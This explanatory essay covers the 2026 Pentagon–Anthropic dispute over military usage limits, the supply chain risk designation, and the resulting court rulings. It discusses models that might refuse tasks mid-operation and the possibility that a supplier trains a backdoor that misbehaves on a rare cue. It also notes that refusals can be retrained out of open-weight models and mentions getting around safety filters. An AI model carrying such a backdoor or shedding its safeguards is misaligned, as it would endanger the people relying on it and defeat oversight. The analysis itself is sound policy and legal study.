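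All of this makes OpenAI's arrangement look stronger than Anthropic's on paper. Rosen points out that the full scope of the safeguards remains uncertain while the contract is unpublished, so it is hard to judge how much stronger the arrangement is.

### Could a supplier make the model fail during an operation?

The Pentagon feared that a supplier would have too much control. In a March 2, 2026 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

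Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static, meaning that using it does not change the numbers produced by training. Anthropic has no remote switch, can't log in to the department's systems, and can't patch the model like ordinary software. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. The testers give the new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.

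This reply largely succeeded on technical grounds. By August the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded, in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic accepts, however, that it can influence its models until the military deploys them. Whoever trains a model could, in theory, teach it to misbehave in response to a rare cue, and testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts it will receive. The Pentagon's concern about sabotage is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, including those that accept any lawful use. A saboteur would be much more likely to agree to whatever terms the customer wanted than to dispute them publicly.

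A model can also fail without anyone intending it to. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying at the May hearing in Washington that "the model is still unpredictable". He is right, and the model would still be unpredictable if Anthropic dropped both of its restrictions.

The Pentagon's better argument concerns dependence over months and years. Its lawyers claimed that Anthropic might cut off access at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic couldn't shut off an installed copy, but it could decline to supply the next model, and an army that had built its planning around Claude would slowly fall behind. AFPI, a policy group that backed the government in court, argued that a supplier's ability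 to "withhold, alter, or condition access" is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

In February, Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider and to keep its models available until the move was complete. Such an offer doesn't bind Anthropic's future management, but a contract could, by including a long notice period and a right to keep using the installed version. In September, the appeals court nevertheless upheld one of the Pentagon's two exclusions of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

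Michael described another way a restriction might delay an operation. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving operations and says it proposed contract language to rule one out. Even if Michael is right, the software would have let officers carry on without the call, and they would have waited only because they had chosen to comply with the contract.

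The facts Anthropic cites in its defence to show that it can't interfere with an operation also show that it can't enforce its limits. OpenAI, by contrast, runs and updates its classifiers and claims full discretion over them. If they can block requests, OpenAI can change what the system will answer during an operation. The Pentagon signed OpenAI's contract even though that power would be closer to the danger in Michael's memo than anything Anthropic could do to an installed copy of Claude.

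The military and the developer could reduce this conflict by testing one version of the filter together and keeping it unchanged for an agreed period. If a later update caused trouble, the military would have the right to return to the tested version. Commanders would then know in advance what the system would refuse. The developer would keep a working safeguard but could not react quickly when someone found a way around it.

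### Going elsewhere

The Pentagon can also avoid a restriction by using another model. In a meeting on February 24, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The simplest substitute is a rival's model without the restriction, and by May the department had several.

Changing supplier still took time. Claude remained the main AI tool of US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March, after the president had ordered agencies to stop using it. Abiri attributes this to how deeply Palantir's Maven software depended on Claude. The order allowed a six-month phase-out, so the military was not defying it, but the length of the phase-out suggests that switching is difficult. Each new model needs its own security tests, and staff have to learn where it makes mistakes. A company new to classified work may take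 longer to bring in. Anthropic's clearance to support secret projects took 18 months of vetting.

A government can avoid a developer's limits more completely by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its trained numbers, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government which holds the weights has the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can take it away. The government can also retrain the model to remove refusals. A licence might forbid some military uses, as Meta's once did, but the developer would be even less likely than Anthropic to detect a breach.

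Grogan's argument about withdrawal is sound, but his claim that open models have reached the frontier is less convincing. He compares Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1, but newer closed models had overtaken both GPT-4 and o1 by the time he wrote. He also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China. A department that worries about backdoors in American models will presumably worry more about them in Chinese ones. Holding the weights allows it to test a model for as long as it likes, but does not reveal what the model learned in training.

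In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose making the choice of model matter less. State-owned software would send each task to one of several models, convert the answer into a common format, check it against the state's own rules and pass it to a person, who alone could authorise an action. If a supplier withdrew or changed its policy, the software would send the work to another model. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask in advance whether a mission could continue if this happened.

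The proposal is conceptual and untested. Two models that answer in the same format can still make quite different errors when telling a radar from a lorry, so switching quickly between them in wartime could itself be dangerous. The design would also help a developer in ways that Wei and Shu do not discuss. It logs every prompt, model version, human intervention and outcome, which is nearly everything an auditor would need, and it forbids a model's output from triggering a strike directly. A military that built such a system would be following something close to Anthropic's rule, but it would be doing so voluntarily and could stop at any time.

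### What a restriction still does

If a rival will supply the same service, a developer's restriction can keep only its own model out of fully autonomous weapons. That may be reason enough for a company that thinks the use is wrong, but the case is less clear if the aim is fewer mistaken strikes. According to Anthropic, officials described Claude as "far and away the best" model. If they were right, and the department had built the same weapon with a weaker model, the refusal could have made the weapon worse.

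The delay has some value, however. Replacing a model already in use takes months and requires new tests and paperwork, and officials or legislators may reconsider during that time. Most of this benefit is lost if a new supplier already has its limits and technology ready.

A restriction may also work through the customer's own staff. Large organisations employ lawyers and contracting officers who read terms and tell people to follow them, whether or not the supplier is watching. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove a clause that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which is some evidence that officers did not feel free to ignore it. The evidence is not strong, since Hegseth also objected on principle to any supplier having a veto. Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation. There may well have been none, but he could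 not see the prompts, so he was poorly placed to know.

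## How did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

The dispute began as a contract negotiation in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's terms for military customers already included its limits, and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security problem. Both sides have since described the talks in court filings, interviews and anonymous briefings. They agree on most of the dates and demands, but not on what Anthropic said about missile defence or a raid in Venezuela.

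### Exceptions for drones and missiles

Under Secretary Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contract came with 25 pages of terms, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. If so, he had good reason to reopen the terms, since planning strikes is a large part of a military headquarters' work.

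That autumn the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

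Michael challenged the weapons restriction with hypothetical cases. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and only an automated laser can shoot them down in time. In another, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile. He had in mind Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would place some of its weapons in orbit. He argued that people could not be stationed in space to pick out a warhead among decoys in that time, but AI might be able to identify the warhead and choose which weapon to fire.

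Michael himself said that Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both cases. But Anthropic's answer about missiles angered him, and it was the source of his claim that the department would have to call the company in real time. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Anthropic's spokesman called that claim "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence.

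The Pentagon's versions of the exchange differ. Michael dated it to December 4 in a court declaration, while a defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a meeting in January and a nuclear missile. Both versions include the phone call, and Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm it. The Pentagon and Anthropic could both be telling the truth if someone at Anthropic suggested a call in the meeting and the company's lawyers wrote a standing exception into the drafts, which would make a call unnecessary.

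Michael also objected to exceptions in general. He said on the *All-In* podcast that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. This is a better argument than the missile example, because no list of exceptions can cover every future weapon. But Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so the negotiators could have added new exceptions when they renewed it. That would have been harder if the military had by then built much of its planning around Claude.

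The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for operator-supervised base defences is much like the one Michael wanted, and Anthropic could have copied it into its contract. Michael told the podcast that the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, and that an interception in space carried little risk. Both sides therefore accepted that a weapon may choose its own targets in some settings where a mistake would probably hurt few people, but they disagreed about who should decide which settings those were.

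### A memo and a raid

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department (Department of War, 2026). He directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and its staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

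The memo turned a demand that Michael had made in negotiations into a rule for every supplier, though it doesn't name Anthropic. This left his negotiators little room to accept even a carefully written exception. Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. A department that replaces its models this often needs its suppliers to keep cooperating, so a disagreement over terms is more serious than it would be for a product bought once.

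The same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that reportedly used Claude through Palantir's software. An Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had played a part, according to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

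Michael called the episode the real "trigger point". He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been trying to obtain classified information, and had implied that it might withdraw Claude or add a guardrail that would stop an operation. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covers a raid by soldiers on a foreign leader. Michael wrote in his March memo on Anthropic that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use an Anthropic executive had questioned, which was probably this one. That seems to contradict his complaint that the terms banned strike planning, unless Anthropic had loosened them by January or the military had used Claude only for intelligence.

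The raid also made the Pentagon notice how much it relied on one company. Claude was then the only frontier model authorised for its classified networks. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He raised this with Hegseth and called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but Claude could still refuse a task because of its training. The department would have needed a second supplier even if Anthropic had dropped both exceptions.

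### The ultimatum

By February, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to allow the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". An official complained to Axios about a large grey area around Anthropic's exceptions and said that the department could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. The official also conceded that the other companies were "just behind" Anthropic in specialised government work.

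Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses, although his memo had given officials until July to change the contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

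Amodei refused on February 26. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, saying Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He said such weapons also needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so permission for "any lawful use" would let it use AI to combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

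In an email to Michael on January 15, Amodei had written that the limits reflected a manufacturer's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. A customer could address this modest claim with better tests. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Reliability was therefore only part of its reason, and the Pentagon had some grounds for seeing a clash of values as well.

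Michael responded on social media by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex", Fortune (2026) reported. In another post, he said the department wanted to use AI without having to call Amodei for permission to shoot down drone swarms, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. Two days earlier, in the meeting with Hegseth, Amodei had repeated that Claude could help automate missile defence.

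At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

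### Why insist, and why refuse?

A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". If the department did not plan to use Claude in such weapons, it would have given up little by conceding the point.

The Pentagon had reasons to refuse Anthropic's restrictions even if nobody meant to break them. The two sides could disagree, for example, about whether Anthropic's word "entirely" exempts a weapon that an officer watches and can stop. A commander would then have to consider a supplier's reading of a contract along with the law and orders from superiors. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," the official said. The department also buys from many companies, and if Anthropic kept its two limits, it could expect others to ask for their own.

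But Michael's own account suggests the simpler explanation that he expected to need the permission. He called the public argument about autonomous weapons a "red herring", yet told the podcast that he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". He spoke of armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles as well as missile defence. This would help explain the Pentagon's insistence, but it makes the official's claim that the dispute had nothing to do with autonomous weapons less plausible.

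The department also pointed out that it had to obey the law whatever Anthropic's terms said. But the main check on autonomous weapons is the department's own directive, so Anthropic had reason to want a limit that the department could not revise alone.

Anthropic's position has a similar difficulty. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military. He meant to show that they did not harm the Pentagon, but his point also makes it harder to explain why Anthropic risked its contract over a use that nobody had yet requested.

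Anthropic's best reason for objecting in advance was that signing the contract was its main chance to set a condition. It could not easily object later, when it would not see how the military used Claude. The use it objected to was also plausible. Hegseth's January memo included a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it, so such agents could end up doing what Anthropic's terms forbade.

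This justifies having a condition, though not necessarily the one Anthropic chose. A company worried about reliability could have offered to lift the ban for any weapon that passed agreed tests. Without such tests, a customer may reasonably read the ban as an open-ended veto.

Michael suspected a different motive, telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. The publicity may well have helped with both. But the ban on autonomous warfare had been in Anthropic's military terms since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, months before the dispute began. Anonymous Pentagon officials were also briefing reporters on the talks, so the leaks don't show much about either side's motives.

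### Were the two threats contradictory?

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude that product from contracts. The statute Hegseth used against Anthropic in the California case concerns the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. The designation would have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems, whereas the Act would have kept it there against Anthropic's wishes.

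Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to security. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, made much the same point in August.

The two threats don't contradict each other as negotiating tactics. According to the court record, Hegseth presented them as alternatives, and a customer can threaten to walk away or to compel a sale without saying which it would prefer. A senior official told Albergotti that Hegseth would do both at once, which is harder to defend. Even so, an army can badly need a product and also fear depending on the company that makes it, which is what worried Michael after the Venezuela raid.

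The contradiction is real if one takes the sabotage claim literally. A saboteur's best opportunity comes during training, so forcing one to keep supplying new models would repeat that opportunity with each model. Hegseth's decision to keep Claude for another six months is almost as hard to reconcile with the claim, though he also had to avoid leaving analysts without a working tool.

It is unclear whether the act would have worked. Albergotti thought the Pentagon would most likely use it, but added that Anthropic might argue in court that the act did not apply to software. An order could perhaps have made Anthropic license its current model without restrictions, which would have been easy because the limits on Claude Gov were contractual. It would have been much harder to make engineers train the next model well for a purpose they opposed. Hegseth eventually chose to exclude Anthropic instead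 of using the act.

### From designation to removal

The formal paperwork followed the announcement. In a memo of March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat to national security during what began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". His reasons included the terms Anthropic insisted on, the approval role he believed it wanted, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each citing a different statute, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out.

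On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The Pentagon probably still wanted Claude and was using the designation to get better terms, since it is hard to believe Michael thought he was about to sign with a saboteur.

The same day, The Information published a memo Amodei had written to his staff on February 27. In it he said that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised on March 5, when the Pentagon announced the designation, and said Anthropic would sue. The leak can't have made a deal easier, but it didn't cause the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before the leak.

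The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* reports that the designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the US military, while Amodei said they could still use it in other work. Microsoft's lawyers interpreted the designation the same way, and the company kept offering Claude to customers other than the department.

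The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from March 5, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products, but they missed the deadline. On September 3, after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not fully in agreement about the company. On September 11, officials gave Vincent details of a fast-tracked migration to other frontier models, some tuned for military use.

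On October 5, ten days after the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people had told its reporters that Claude was still widely used, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. These people said staff had used it as recently as the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement, according to its article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Nobody outside the department has confirmed that the removal is complete.

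Hegseth's January memo had called for systems whose parts the military could replace as quickly as commercial companies do, but removing Claude took more than seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such tools are "not just plug and play". Anthropic's relations with the White House had meanwhile improved. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that Trump met Amodei there twice in the week before the Pentagon's statement.

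## May a government exclude a supplier that keeps such limits?

The Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic never disputed this. Its lawsuits challenged measures that also restricted what other companies could do.

Suppose a contractor makes logistics software for the Army and scheduling software for hospitals, and uses Claude to draft some of the code for both. If the Pentagon merely declines to buy Claude, the contractor can keep using it. If the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its supply chain, the contractor has to stop using Claude on the Army job. Hegseth's post of February 27 would have affected the hospital work too, because it covered all of a military contractor's dealings with Anthropic. Trump's order of the same day applied even to agencies with no part in national security.

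### Two statutes

On March 3, Hegseth made two formal determinations against Anthropic, each under a different law. Congress wrote one of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

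| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| The result | Someone spies on the system, or denies, disrupts or degrades its function | Someone spies through the product, or denies, disrupts or manipulates its function |
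| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

Under either law, the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Unlike Section 3252, Section 4713 also gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless the matter is urgent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon had never publicly used Section 3252 against any company.

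### Four rulings in six months

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post while the case went on. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction restored the position before February 27, so the Pentagon could still drop Claude by ordinary means. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. She wrote that questions about autonomous weapons and surveillance were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, endorsed that passage because it considers those questions a matter for Congress.

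The injunction could not cover the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend that designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. In their order, reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during the war against Iran. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic that spring, although Lin had blocked the parallel designation.

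Lin's final decision, on August 27, mostly favored Anthropic. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in two petitions that the court had combined in June (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao, and Henderson dissented.

### Can an openly declared restriction be "manipulation"?

In his March memo, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition in Section 3252. Lin disagreed, reading the section as covering covert acts and hacks, not a position a supplier states openly in a negotiation. The Pentagon had once read it in much the same way, describing the danger in its 2012 instructions as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

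The government also argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no evidence for that inference. She reasoned that if insisting on terms and asking about one operation were enough to justify the label, the secretary could apply it to any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

The Pentagon had an easier argument under Section 4713. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He rejected the argument that "sabotage" and "maliciously" imply a bad motive throughout the definition. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the ruling depended on "what Anthropic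 does, not why Anthropic does it".

The wording supports this reading. Congress had the 2010 definition as a model, yet in 2018 it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", so it presumably meant the 2018 law to reach further.

How much further the definition reaches is less clear. Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as taking "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company does these things to its own product. On that reading, an accounting program that blocks the deletion of audit records would meet the definition if an agency wanted them deleted. The reading also makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant, because a supplier that innocently added an unwanted function would still be manipulating the product. That redundancy is a good reason to look for a narrower meaning, although Congress may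 simply have written a loose list, as it often does.

Henderson would have read the law more narrowly, keeping it closer to sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises her view that Congress meant threats such as foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

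Openness matters here because a customer can test for a declared restriction, plan around it, or buy something else. It can do none of this with a hidden defect, which is the best reason for having a special power to exclude suppliers. But a declared restriction can still do harm if it stops a system from working during an operation. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models that shut down and cause an operation to fail.

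It is harder to say whether the facts fit that worry. The majority relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it trains restrictions into Claude, on tasks that Claude had refused for government users, and on the dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply new versions.

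In the California case, the government did not dispute that the ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Katsas's argument therefore depends on a prediction that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic was certainly able to, but the evidence that it was willing is weaker, since it had trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial model does. Still, a court reviewing a national security decision asks only whether the secretary's fear was reasonable, and the majority's conclusion is easier to defend on that standard.

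The prediction would apply at least as well to other suppliers, including OpenAI, which uses classifiers. If the majority is right about the definition, the law treats OpenAI's technology no differently, and OpenAI avoids designation because the Pentagon trusts it or likes its contract.

### Excluded for refusing, or for speaking?

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for speaking on public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

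The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found for Anthropic on every point. Hegseth's post accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance" appeared the day after Amodei publicly refused, before officials had written any assessment of the risk. Michael's memo also complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. But the usage limits were not new, and the department had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

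Government lawyers replied that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin answered by citing one of their own filings, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If the department feared this, signing the contract would not have removed the fear, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation. This weakens the government's explanation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's speech was the real reason.

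The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. The order of events supports this, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public statement and carried out the threat when Anthropic refused his terms. Lin pointed out that newspapers were already covering the dispute when Hegseth made the threat. Even so, he had asked Anthropic to sign his terms, not to stop speaking publicly.

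The refusal explains fairly well why the Pentagon would want Claude out of its own systems. It doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to drop the model too, or why a military contractor could not use it for hospitals. Those wider measures are the best evidence of punishment, and Lin considered them, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 designation. This explains only part of the difference between the courts, because Lin also found that the formal Section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth had signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 designation.

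A supplier's right to speak also limits the government's freedom not to buy. When the government acts as a customer, courts let it end a contract over a supplier's speech if its interests in running its business outweigh that right. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond managing contracts. She also held that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, though Lin thought it obviously would be.

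### Notice, paperwork and less intrusive measures

Section 3252 gives the supplier no hearing, so Congress required other checks instead. The secretary must consult officials, make written findings, and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not be enough. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

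Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measure. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although he worked in a different office and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI when the department reorganised in 2025, but he did not claim that anyone had changed the regulation. He finished the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because they concerned the main safeguards in the law.

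Lin also held that the Constitution required notice before the designation, whatever the statute allowed. She relied on an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, which held that the Pentagon must normally give notice and share its unclassified evidence before it labels a firm a "Chinese military company". She saw no reason to give Anthropic less. If officials had asked, Anthropic could have told them that it had no access to deployed models, which would have resolved the main concern raised in the memo.

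Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic had received enough process, because the Pentagon promptly told it of the exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. Section 4713 allows an agency to exclude a supplier before giving it notice and a chance to respond in urgent cases, and Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest. His declaration is hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for six months. Stopping contractors from building Claude into new systems could have been urgent even while the old ones kept running, but a few weeks' notice would have done little harm there too.

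According to Anthropic's petition, the majority excused any remaining shortfalls because earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is probably true, since he had publicly called the decision final. But it is an odd reason to excuse him from listening first, because the law would then require less of an official the more firmly he had made up his mind.

Whether milder measures were available depends on the difference between not buying from a supplier and excluding it. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed after the May hearing that the department had chosen a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing. The government argued in California that ordinary purchasing would leave Anthropic in place as a subcontractor. This argument has some merit, because the Pentagon could cancel every contract with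 Anthropic and still have Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

Lin replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Her second answer is weaker because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude, and applies only once officials have found grounds to bar the supplier. The Pentagon could more simply have required in Palantir's next contract that its software work without Claude. It would have had to negotiate this with each partner, probably at some cost, but would not have needed to call any supplier a security threat.

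AFPI, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while it keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its preferred clause or find another supplier, but it less clearly justifies forbidding an Army contractor to draft logistics code with Claude, since Anthropic's limits on weapons would hardly ever affect that work.

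### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts did not disagree about the meaning of either statute. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and treated Section 3252 as the narrower law. A company that poses no risk of sabotage by an adversary, and so falls outside Section 3252, can still fall under the other statute, whose definition covers manipulation by anyone.

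The two courts did disagree about what the Constitution requires, on nearly the same facts. Lin found retaliation and inadequate notice, while Katsas and Rao found neither. They also reached opposite conclusions on whether Hegseth had justified rejecting milder measures, a finding both statutes require. Neither court has to follow the other. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about speech or notice, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the dispute.

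In practice, the two results are compatible. Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government conceded he had no legal authority to impose. She also stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had made no final decision. Any agency may still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

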